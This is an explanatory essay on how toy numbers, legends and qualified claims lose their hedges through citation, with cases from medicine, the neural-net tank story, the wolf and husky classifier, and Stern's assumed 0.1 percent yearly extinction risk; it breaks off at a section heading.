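# How toy numbers and illustrative examples come to be repeated as facts in AI safety

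## How a qualified claim becomes an accepted fact

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on supposition. They invent numbers so that a calculation can start, simplify systems until mathematics can handle them, imagine machines that nobody has built, and put existing machines into contrived situations. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, could hardly do without these methods. But the supposition can drop out when somebody else repeats the result. An invented sentence shows the steps:

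- Suppose that one in ten AI systems hides its mistakes from its operators.
- Our tests suggest that about one in ten AI systems hides its mistakes from its operators.
- One in ten AI systems hides its mistakes from its operators.

The first writer makes no claim about the world. The second version attributes the made-up number to tests that nobody ran, but a reader can still tell that the writer had doubts and can ask to see the tests. The third version contains neither the doubt nor any sign that there is something to look up.

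A statement's qualifications are the words that limit it, such as "suppose", "in this model" or "of those who answered". A folk fact is a claim that people widely repeat as established although its source does not establish it. A claim's citation trail is the chain of sources that leads from a current statement of the claim back to the first one.

Such trails tend to lead back to one of several kinds of source. A stylized figure is a number that an author chose, without measuring anything, to make a calculation or an argument possible. For example, a statistics teacher might set the frequency of a disease at one in a thousand so that the class can work through a calculation. A toy model is a system deliberately simplified so that researchers can analyse it fully, such as an economy with two people and one good. In a thought experiment, an author tests an idea by imagining a situation, without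 running or observing anything. A staged test is a real experiment on an AI system, in a situation designed to bring out a particular behaviour.

A personal probability is a number stating how confident one person is, with no frequency data behind it. An insurer can base an estimate of house fires on counts of houses, but a researcher who puts existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at 10 percent has no counts of extinctions to use. Personal probabilities are respectable tools, but they depend on a qualification of only a few words to identify them as one person's judgment.

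### Statements in a laboratory

The best-known account of how claims lose their qualifications is *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's time as an observer in Roger Guillemin's hormone research laboratory at the Salk Institute from 1975 to 1977. It sorts the statements that scientists wrote and spoke there into five types. Type 1 is conjecture, common in private talk and at the end of papers. Type 2 is a claim whose wording draws attention to the state of the evidence ("seems to be", "it is unlikely that"). Type 3 is an assertion accompanied by a remark about it, such as which group reported it and in what year. Type 4 is the assertion alone, as a textbook would state it ("A has a certain relationship with B"). Type 5 is a fact that scientists in the field take for granted and state only when a newcomer asks.

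Latour and Woolgar called the qualifying words around a claim "modalities". Removing them turns a type 3 statement into a type 4 statement, so "the structure was reported to be X" becomes "the structure is X". In their account, scientists try to get colleagues to remove the modalities from their claims, preferably while citing the paper. One of the laboratory's papers was cited 62 times in 53 later papers between 1974 and 1977. Thirty-one of these used its conclusion as a fact, four confirmed it with new data, and one paper raised a doubt about a measurement. Latour and Woolgar also warned against judging a statement's status by its grammar alone. A reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that fallible people produced the result, or strengthen it by showing that the writer did not make it up.

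Science normally proceeds by this sort of borrowing, and it usually does no harm. Small (2023), in *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?*, objected that Latour and Woolgar never explain why scientists drop the qualifications from some statements and keep them on others. Small argues that it depends on the evidence. He reworked the history of the laboratory's most famous topic, the "releasing factors" by which one part of the brain was thought to control the pituitary gland, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when evidence comes in. He began at even odds between that theory and its rival, then estimated how probable each early finding was under each theory. For example, he gave the finding that cutting certain blood vessels stopped hormone secretion a probability of 0.7 under the first theory and 0.4 under the rival, which multiplies the odds by 1.75. Five such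 findings, two of them unfavourable, raised the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.64.

Small took those likelihoods from a five-step scale of his own, so the 0.64 is closer to a personal probability than to a measurement. The structure of the argument doesn't depend on those values. A finding that favours a theory should raise confidence in it, while a paper that repeats the theory without adding evidence should leave the odds unchanged. Scientists are right to drop a qualification when the evidence has grown, but a claim becomes a folk fact when its wording grows more certain without new evidence.

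The change from qualified claim to accepted fact is easy to miss because it can depend on only a word or two. De Waard and Pander Maat (2012), in *Epistemic Modality and Knowledge Attribution in Scientific Discourse*, checked 812 clauses in two biology papers for four kinds of marker: auxiliary verbs such as "might", adverbs and adjectives such as "possibly", reporting verbs such as "suggest", and references. Every clause that expressed less than full certainty had at least one marker, and clauses with none read as accepted fact. They acknowledged that two papers are a small sample. In one of those papers, *A genetic screen implicates miRNA-372 and miRNA-373 as oncogenes*, Voorhoeve and colleagues (2006) wrote that two small RNA molecules disable a defence against tumours "possibly through direct inhibition" of a particular gene. Without "possibly", the sentence is still grammatical and can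 still cite the same experiment.

*Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions* (Prieto, Deus and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hedging erosion" for the gradual loss of hedging words along a chain of citations. In its surveys, 375 biomedical researchers rated the certainty of 45 assertions, and their ratings pointed to three distinguishable levels. A hedge can therefore weaken considerably before readers would place the sentence at a different level.

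### The 1980 letter on addiction

Medicine has a documented case with serious stakes. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had searched the files of a Boston drug-monitoring programme covering 39,946 hospitalized patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction, one of them major. That is about one case for every 3,000 patients who received the drugs.

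The letter's closing sentence limited the claim to drugs used in hospitals and patients with no history of addiction. The letter's own heading omitted both limits. The letter also contained nothing on doses, length of treatment, or what happened to patients after discharge, all of which a doctor would need to know before prescribing opioids for years of back pain.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) examined how later articles cited the letter by Porter and Jick. It found 608 citations up to the end of March 2017, and two reviewers independently judged how each one portrayed the letter. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2 percent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal printed around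 the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose noticeably after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

Some authors went much further than omission. One described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", in a passage that CBS News quoted. According to Wikipedia's article on the letter, a writer in *Scientific American* (1990) called it an "extensive study" and one in *Time* (2001) called it a "landmark study". Jick told NPR Illinois (2017) that in nearly 400 papers on drug safety he and his colleagues had never had one end up in "such a bizarre and unhealthy situation".

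The misquotation is better established than the harm it did. Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the citation pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by allaying prescribers' fears, but they counted how papers cited the letter, which cannot show what prescribers read or why they prescribed. Becker, in a 2017 editorial in the *BMJ*, thought the letter alone unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. CBS News dropped the "we believe", much as earlier citations had dropped "hospitalized", and told its audience that "that is how" the letter had helped seed a nationwide epidemic. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*, an article about the letter's misuse, reported four addictions among nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs". Porter and Jick's figure for patients given the drugs was 11,882, so the article made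 addiction look more than three times rarer than the letter had.

The *New England Journal* attached an editor's note to the 1980 letter when it published the count. Leung and colleagues observed that citations affirming the letter had already become much less common by then.

### Greenberg's citation network

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) mapped citations across a whole literature, rather than the distortion of one source, as happened with Porter and Jick. He studied the belief that the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein known from the brains of Alzheimer's patients. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that addressed this belief, and the 675 citations they gave in connection with it. He then marked each citation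 as supportive, neutral or critical and analysed the citations as a network.

Ten of the papers contained original data on the central question. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, examined a total of 35 patients. Of these, 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in tissue sections that typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to original data, and the six critical papers received the rest. Greenberg called this citation bias. Later papers left out the critical data, which nobody had rebutted in print.

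Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean the growth of support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. He measured it with citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths, and 95 percent of them ran through four review articles by a single research group. It took 636 supportive citations to produce this many paths, because paths multiply whenever a much-cited article cites others.

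The remaining distortions concern what authors did to the content of a source:

- Citation diversion alters the meaning of what a paper reports. One team found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two; three later papers cited this as confirmation.
- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. The authors of one paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited them for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage.
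- A dead-end citation leads to a paper with nothing on the point at issue. Of 37 citations that authors gave for the claim about early deposits, nine were of this kind.
- Back-door invention presents conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers.

Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals under freedom-of-information law and found bias or invention in eight. In a simulation, he changed the supportive statements to also acknowledge the critical findings, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He did not attribute the whole pattern to bad faith. Researchers who get a negative result have little to write about afterwards, and people who adopt a prevailing view may never see the data against it.

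Greenberg studied only one belief, and his results depend heavily on how he read the papers, although a colleague checked the extraction of text and citations for 17 percent of them. Others have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the claims that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. Across 3,693 documents, between 60 and 80 percent of citation paths ended in a source that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Some authors had turned "up to 40 percent" and "40 to 45 percent" into a plain 40. Claims hardened in this way in about 9 percent of paths, but in about 8 percent authors added a hedge that their source lacked.

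### Why AI safety is exposed

In the hormone research, once chemists had worked out the structure of the releasing factor TRF, laboratories could buy it as a white powder and use it in other experiments, which might have exposed a serious mistake about it. Much AI safety research has the same protection because it consists of experiments on existing systems that others can repeat. But the field's largest questions concern events that have not happened, such as the loss of human control over advanced AI. A wrong number about such an event can circulate for years without causing any experiment to fail, so the wording of the original source may be the only check on it.

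Where a claim is published also matters. Much of the field's work appears first on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review and often revised in numbered versions. An author may withdraw a claim in a comment far below the post, or in the third version of a preprint, while people who read only the original keep quoting it. Public posting also lets critics reply within hours, next to the text they are criticizing, which readers of Porter and Jick could not do in 1980.

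Peer review would offer limited protection. Greenberg drew his network from the indexed medical literature, and Prieto and colleagues point out that reviewers may not know a claim's history or notice a small change from one paper to the next. Only a comparable count could show whether qualified claims become accepted facts more often in AI safety than in medicine.

### True, supported, useful

Finding that a cited source does not support a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Greenberg ran no experiments on β amyloid and left its role in the disease open. Puy and colleagues did test whether two poorly sourced numbers were right, by recalculating irrigation's shares of water withdrawals and crop production from the available data and models. Its share of withdrawals ranged from 45 to 90 percent, with 95 percent of the results between 70 and 85, so the familiar 70 is roughly right, though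 rather low. Its share of crop production, which they tested on wheat and maize, ranged from 18 to 50 percent, and four-fifths of the results fell below the familiar 40.

Critics who show that an author made up a probability of AI catastrophe have not shown that catastrophe is unlikely. But people convinced of the danger are still wrong to cite the number as a finding.

A claim can be useful without being true. A toy model that describes no real system may still show which assumption a conclusion depends on, and a stylized figure can teach a method even if it is false. But the claim has to suit the use. "About 70 percent" is accurate enough to explain why water policy so often begins with farming. The developers of the land model CLM4.5 use the same figure as a numeric input to calculate how wet the soil should be, where the difference between 45 and 90 percent matters.

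## The neural network that was said to detect the weather instead of tanks

People who teach or write about AI have long illustrated one of its pitfalls with a story about the US Army. In the usual telling, Army researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. It sorted every photograph correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. Somebody eventually noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

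The story's technical point is sound. Developers hold back some examples from training to catch a network that has only memorized the rest. But this check can't catch an accidental pattern that runs through all the photographs, because the network can use the pattern on the held-back ones too. Researchers call this problem dataset bias.

The researchers in the story are hard to find. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions, the earliest full one in print dating from 1992, and concludes that the event "probably never happened".

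### What changes from one version to the next

Branwen's list runs backwards from 2017, and almost every detail varies:

- **The period.** The 1992 version puts the work in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network that dates from the late 1950s. Other tellers prefer the 1980s, and a lecturer at Rice University in 2002 chose the Gulf War of 1991.
- **The army and its task.** Most tellers have the US Army looking for hidden tanks. In Gordon Rugg's *Using Statistics* (2007), NATO researchers want to tell their own tanks from those of the Warsaw Pact. N. Katherine Hayles, in the essay *Computing the Human* (2006), has an army trying to tell real tanks from plywood cut-outs.
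- **The photographs.** Neil Fraser's web page *Neural Network Follies* (1998) gives the number as 200, half of them locked in a vault until the test. The 1992 version has only "a number of pictures".
- **The telltale feature.** This is usually sun or cloud, but tellers disagree about which went with the tanks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed the darkroom in a 2011 video: technicians had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker. In Blay Whitby's *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012) it is the angle of the shadows, because the photographer came in the morning for the tanks and after lunch for the empty range.
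- **The discovery.** Minsky's researchers find their mistake within hours, and Rugg's only after a failed demonstration to the military. In the Rice lecture the network controls unmanned tanks, which do nothing on sunny days and fire wildly on hazy ones.

One correspondent, Chris Brew, remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

The missing citation trail is stronger evidence against the story than its contradictions are, since people garble real events too. Branwen points out that the references for a true story usually lead, after a few steps, to an obscure report that differs from the popular version but is recognizably its origin. The references for the tank story stop at a fairly recent book or article. In the same video, Minsky described a similar mistake that he had spotted himself in a friend's music data, but he placed the tanks only at "one of our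 research institutions".

The programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for the source two years before the newest versions on Branwen's list appeared. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), he gave three reasons for thinking that somebody had made the story up. The earliest tellers he had found already called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he reckoned that the event could only have happened five to ten years earlier. The story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts. And nobody had come forward to set the record straight. In 2017 Kaufman added a note to the page withdrawing this estimate of the date, because a commenter had shown him a 1964 paper and he realized people had been working on the problem for much longer than he had thought.

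### How the doubts disappeared and came back

The 1992 version comes from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. The article introduces the story with the words "consider the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus also told it, in almost the same words, in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. But the book, as Kaufman noticed, says only "consider one of connectionism's first applications", which gives readers no warning that the story may be a legend. Both texts appeared in 1992, so Dreyfus may have cut "the legend of" from the book, or the brothers may have added it to the article. Neither text gives a source.

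Null and Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*, first published in 2003, describes how one might train a network to find tanks, then says that the US military ran a research project "exactly like the one we just described". The third edition still included the account. It closely resembles Fraser's 1998 web page. Both have 200 photographs with half kept secret, a suspicious Pentagon that orders more pictures, and random results on the new ones. Both end with the moral that nobody can understand a network of more than a few dozen neurons (Fraser) or more than 10 to 20 (Null and Lobur). Null and Lobur probably drew on Fraser's page or something very like it. Fraser, however, had added: "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter."

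The tank story also entered the technical literature through a television programme. In 1994 Royston Goodacre and two colleagues told it in a tutorial for chemists as an "excellent example" of badly chosen training data, citing an episode of the BBC series *Horizon* broadcast "some time ago". A book on data analysis in science, published in 2000, contains a passage that Branwen judges to be a quotation or close paraphrase of theirs.

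At least nine of the tellers in Branwen's collection express doubt about the story, and they are spread over two decades, so the qualification didn't disappear steadily. In 1994 Fernando Pereira asked the readers of RISKS, an online forum about computer hazards, whether it had really happened or was just "urban folklore". Later writers called it "probably apocryphal" or "probably an urban legend" and told it anyway. They could admit doubt and still use the story, because its lesson about training data holds even if the story is invented. The doubters therefore kept the story in circulation, and some of their readers passed it on without the doubt.

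### A question from the audience

The story may have grown from a real remark. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, in an email that the story "comes from me". Fredkin recalled attending a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier at which somebody presented a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen, who reproduces the email, notes that Fredkin did not claim that anyone had confirmed his suggestion.

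The 1964 paper that reached Kaufman is *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall. In 1962 and 1963 they worked at the electronics company Philco-Ford on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer of their system took one small patch of the picture as input and produced a yes-or-no output, and two further layers weighted these outputs to produce a decision. In a foreword written in 1991, Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough that the Army agency paying for the work classified the final reports. The agency then gave the promised funding to a group working on an optical method. Neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure.

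The way the Philco-Ford team prepared its photographs makes the brightness explanation doubtful. An earlier report from the project, dated 1962, describes an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point in a picture with the points around it. In its simplest form, it adds up the brightness of the four neighbouring points and subtracts four times the brightness of the point in the middle:

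L = left + right + above + below − 4 × centre

If the centre has a brightness of 100 and each neighbour has 90, the result is (4 × 90) − (4 × 100) = −40. If the whole picture is brightened by 50, the result is (4 × 140) − (4 × 150), which is still −40 because the extra light cancels out. The 1962 report states that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". Kanal and Randall then reduced each point to black or white. A system that received only these processed pictures could not simply have measured the total light. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken under similar lighting, from flights too low for clouds to appear.

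This argument works well against Fredkin's suggestion that one picture was bright and the other dim, but less well against the Dreyfus version, in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them. Sunshine gives shadows sharp edges, which the Laplacian preserves.

It also matters only if Fredkin was talking about this project, as Branwen infers. In Branwen's reconstruction, Fredkin heard a talk on Kanal and Randall's work and asked a question that nobody could answer on the spot. Someone in the audience, or Fredkin himself, repeated the point until people took the question for a result. Because the Army had classified the later work, nobody published anything to contradict it. Retellers then added details to make a better story, such as how the researchers found out, and Dreyfus eventually put one version into a widely read book.

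Documents support both ends of this chain, but the links between them are conjecture. Kanal described the project and its classification, Fredkin described his question, and the Dreyfus texts exist. But Fredkin did not name the speaker, and his memory doesn't fit Kanal and Randall especially well. He recalled a trained "random net", whereas Kanal wrote that his group had set the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Fredkin also remembered two pictures of the same field.

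Other groups were doing similar work. A CIA memo of April 1963, *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, describes briefings on two other machines modelled loosely on the brain, whose developers were applying them to reconnaissance photographs. Another report from the CIA's archive, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" and a learning program. Fredkin may have heard somebody from one of these projects, or from one that left no public record.

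At one point Branwen writes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told", arguing that the original researchers prepared their data too carefully to make the mistake. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, since Branwen may not have identified the right researchers. The "probably" in Branwen's summary is about right, because nobody has produced a network, a report or a witness to the failure, and the one person who claims to have started the story remembers doing so by asking a question.

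### From parable to database entry

Yudkowsky had used the story in an essay of August 2008, five years before Fredkin wrote to him. He wrote that he had seen several versions, "sometimes cited as fact", but had never found an original source, and he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". He thought it showed a basic problem in training machines on labelled examples, which may fit a rule that the trainers never had in mind. His book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Negative and Positive Factor in Global Risk* applied the same point to a future machine that learns its goals from examples and so might learn the wrong ones.

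A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, introduced the chapter's version as a "parable" and then quoted it, starting at "Once upon a time, the US Army wanted to use neural networks". The word "parable" was the only warning that readers of the quotation got. But Yudkowsky's admission that he lacked a source led Branwen to start looking for one.

The story has since been entered in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused harm, as *Incident 29*, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The description begins "A potentially apocryphal story", but the fields below it list the United States government, without that qualification, as the system's alleged developer, its deployer and the party harmed. They also give the date of the incident as 20 September 2011 and state that this is not an estimate. No version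 of the story has the Army training its network in 2011. The editors presumably took the date from Branwen's collection, which includes a comment from that day by a reader named Thom Blake, who called the story "Probably apocryphal". An automatic classifier has also filed the entry under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which describes neither the tank story nor dataset bias.

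The AI Incident Database's editors know that the entry is weak. In 2022 they tightened their definition of an incident, downgraded several entries, and listed number 29 as a candidate for later removal because the story "may be apocryphal". It was still listed as an incident in 2026. Readers of the page will see the caveat, but a researcher who downloads the whole database and counts incidents by developer or by type of risk will include this one.

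Even the entry's number is easy to get wrong. The AI Incident Database's page for the US government lists the entry as number 29, with three reports. When the text is copied, the two numbers run together as "Incident 293 Report". The real *Incident 293* is a June 2022 collision in San Francisco between a Toyota Prius and a self-driving car operated by Cruise that injured people in both cars.

### The wolf and the husky

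In a more recent story, a network trained to tell wolves from huskies turns out to have learned only to detect snow. This story has a source that anyone can check, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual decisions of a machine-learning system. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the system's behaviour near one input. For a photograph, it shows which regions counted most towards the answer.

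Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, so they made one. "We trained this bad classifier intentionally", they wrote. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple statistical classifier on features that Google's Inception network had extracted from the photographs. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

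The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten of the classifier's decisions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The researchers asked each student whether they would trust the system in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same ten images with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

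| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. Another weakness is that every student saw the images twice. Some might have spotted the snow on a second look without any help, and being asked the same questions again may have made them suspect that something was wrong. A second group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether this happened. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the experiment was a fair first test of its subject, the students' judgment of a classifier set up to rely on snow.

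In June 2017, just over a year after the paper appeared, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk presented its deliberately planted flaw as a discovery. In the essay *Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do*, he described "how one neural network learned to differentiate between dogs and wolves" by looking at the background, and concluded that it had obviously learned incorrectly. He left out the students, the explanations, and the fact that the classifier was trained badly on purpose. He also put the dogs on grass, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had written only that the huskies' pictures lacked snow. Branwen, who found this retelling, supposes that Nikolaychuk misremembered.

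The original paper may have made the slip easier. Its classifier was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and used a neural network only to supply its features. But in discussing the results, Ribeiro and colleagues referred to what "the neural network was using".

Unlike the tank story, which has no known event behind it, the wolf and husky classifier existed and did exactly what people say it did. But retellings leave out that researchers built it to fail as a test. Readers can then mistake the failure for an accident and treat it as evidence of how often such failures happen, which a deliberate failure can't provide.

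### Networks that did learn the wrong feature

The same paper contains an accidental case that is a better example. Researchers often test text classifiers on "20 newsgroups", a collection of old internet discussion posts, and one standard exercise is to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that got 94.0 percent right on the collection's own test posts. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, half on each, it got 57.3 percent right, when guessing would have given about 50. Much of its success on the posts had come from headers and authors' names, which identify the newsgroup well but are useless outside the collection.

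Removing many of these clues lowered the classifier's score on the collection's own test to 88.6 percent but raised its score on the web pages to 69.0 percent. A developer who looked only at the collection's own test would therefore have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other text.

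The same problem occurs with pictures. Gidi Shperber described a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken aboard fishing boats. His first network solved the problem almost at once but then failed on the organizers' validation images, because it could predict the kind of fish from the boat. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognize cars in one large image collection and tested it on another, where its score fell from 57 to 36 percent. Their method was older than today's neural networks. Branwen also stresses that none of their classifiers' scores fell close to zero, so they had learned something about cars as well as about the collection.

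Some similar stories have weaker evidence than others. News coverage of a skin-cancer classifier reported that it had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because dermatologists measure the spots that worry them. Branwen notes that the scientific paper does not mention the problem. It also isn't clear that the ruler would mislead the classifier in a clinic where dermatologists still measure such spots.

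The real cases also don't show that the tank failure is likely today. Developers of image classifiers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures at random, which makes overall brightness a poor clue. They also usually start from a network trained on a million or more varied images. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe tested one such network by covering parts of a tank photograph, and found that covering the treads made more difference than covering the sky. But that network had been trained on a broad collection, so the test shows little about a network whose training pictures showed tanks only under cloud.

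The closest real match to the tank story comes from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose team wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials, in boxes that each held one class. Student workers photographed the insects in alcohol, one box at a time, and the alcohol formed bubbles whose pattern differed from day to day. The classifier was "surprisingly good", but a saliency map, an image that marks which parts of a photograph influence the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Branwen, who would like writers to use cases such as this one instead of the tanks, quotes Dietterich as saying he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even when there is no particular error to guard against.

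## An economist's assumption reported as the yearly risk of human extinction

The claim that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year comes from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern had only assumed the number so that he could do a calculation. Ten years later, a report on global catastrophes quoted it without making clear that it was an assumption, and journalists were soon telling readers that they were more likely to die in the extinction of humanity than in a car crash.

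### What the assumption was for

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now, while most of the benefits come decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists discount future benefits, counting them for less the further off they are. One reason to do so is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will make less difference to them. Another is pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they are born later. The only reason he accepted for pure time preference was that those people might never exist, because a meteorite or a nuclear war might have wiped out humanity first.

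Stern therefore weighted the welfare of each future year by the probability that somebody would still be there to enjoy it. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, that probability after t years is

weight = e^(−δt)

where δ (delta) is the yearly risk and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, or 0.001. Welfare a hundred years from now then has a weight of e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so it counts for nearly as much as welfare today. If he had set δ at 2 percent, the weight would have been about 0.135.

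The rate for discounting money also includes an allowance for rising wealth:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Stern took η to be 1. With growth of 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 percent, and the 0.1 for the chance of extinction is only a sixteenth of the total. Economists argued hard about the discount rate because Stern's case for strong early action depended on it being so low. They mainly disagreed about how much people today should sacrifice for the future, and few had reason to ask whether 0.1 percent was a good forecast of extinction.

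The same formula gives a probability of extinction of 1 − 0.905, or about 9.5 percent, within a century and 99.3 percent within 5,000 years. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who meant the constant 0.1 percent as a forecast would therefore have to be almost certain that humanity will die out within 10,000 years, which is about how long people have already been farming.

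A forecaster would also have to allow for being wrong about the rate. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2 percent for ever or zero for ever. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is now about one in two. Stern could ignore this uncertainty because he only needed a small positive number to keep the welfare of an endless future from adding up to infinity.

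For Stern's purpose, it was also safer to set the number too high than too low, because a higher risk of extinction shrinks the future benefits of cutting emissions and so weakens his case. But an overestimate makes the case for governments doing more to prevent extinction look stronger than it is.

### From "suggested" to "estimated"

In spring 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report on disasters that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote it while working at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, two research groups in Oxford. Their list included nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and AI, which they thought could cause "massive disruption" in the longer run.

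The fullest account of what happened to Stern's number is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) by Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant. Sandman quotes the report as stating that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. He considers the word technically accurate but misleading, because a reader would have taken it for an ordinary hedge and supposed that Stern had some evidence. The word "assumed" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

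A full-page pull-quote in the report also repeated the sentence about Stern, then introduced the comparison with car crashes with the words "If this estimate is correct". This wording now presented the number as an estimate, though one that might be wrong. Sandman adds that other parts of the report made clear that nobody can estimate the yearly risk of extinction robustly.

The Atlantic repeated the comparison on 29 April in Robinson Meyer's article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016). Under the headline, it quoted the second half of the pull-quote's sentence, starting at "A typical person", and left out the half with the "if". Meyer wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk at 0.1 percent a year. He also presented it as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war, although Stern had meant any catastrophe, including a meteorite. Meyer did report Farquhar's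 caution that he and his co-authors did not expect any of the events in a given ten-year period, and noted that the report treated AI and engineered pandemics as mostly notional threats.

Other writers then credited the number to different sources. On 1 May, the technology site Slashdot published *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a summary by a user called HughPickens.com that credited the 0.1 percent to the Global Challenges Foundation and did not mention Stern. At BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Symons's *Existential risk #1* gave the 9.5 percent per century as the report's own suggestion. On 4 May, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), in *Fortune*, said that the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1 percent chance. A second BioEdge item, *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016), credited the number to "scientists".

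A shared mistake indicates that some of these writers worked from The Atlantic instead of the report. Meyer, Geier and Symons all placed the Global Challenges Foundation in the UK, but it is in Stockholm, according to its own description, quoted in Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The three could have made the mistake independently, since the report's authors were in Oxford, but Symons also quoted an interview from Meyer's article.

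### The comparison with car crashes

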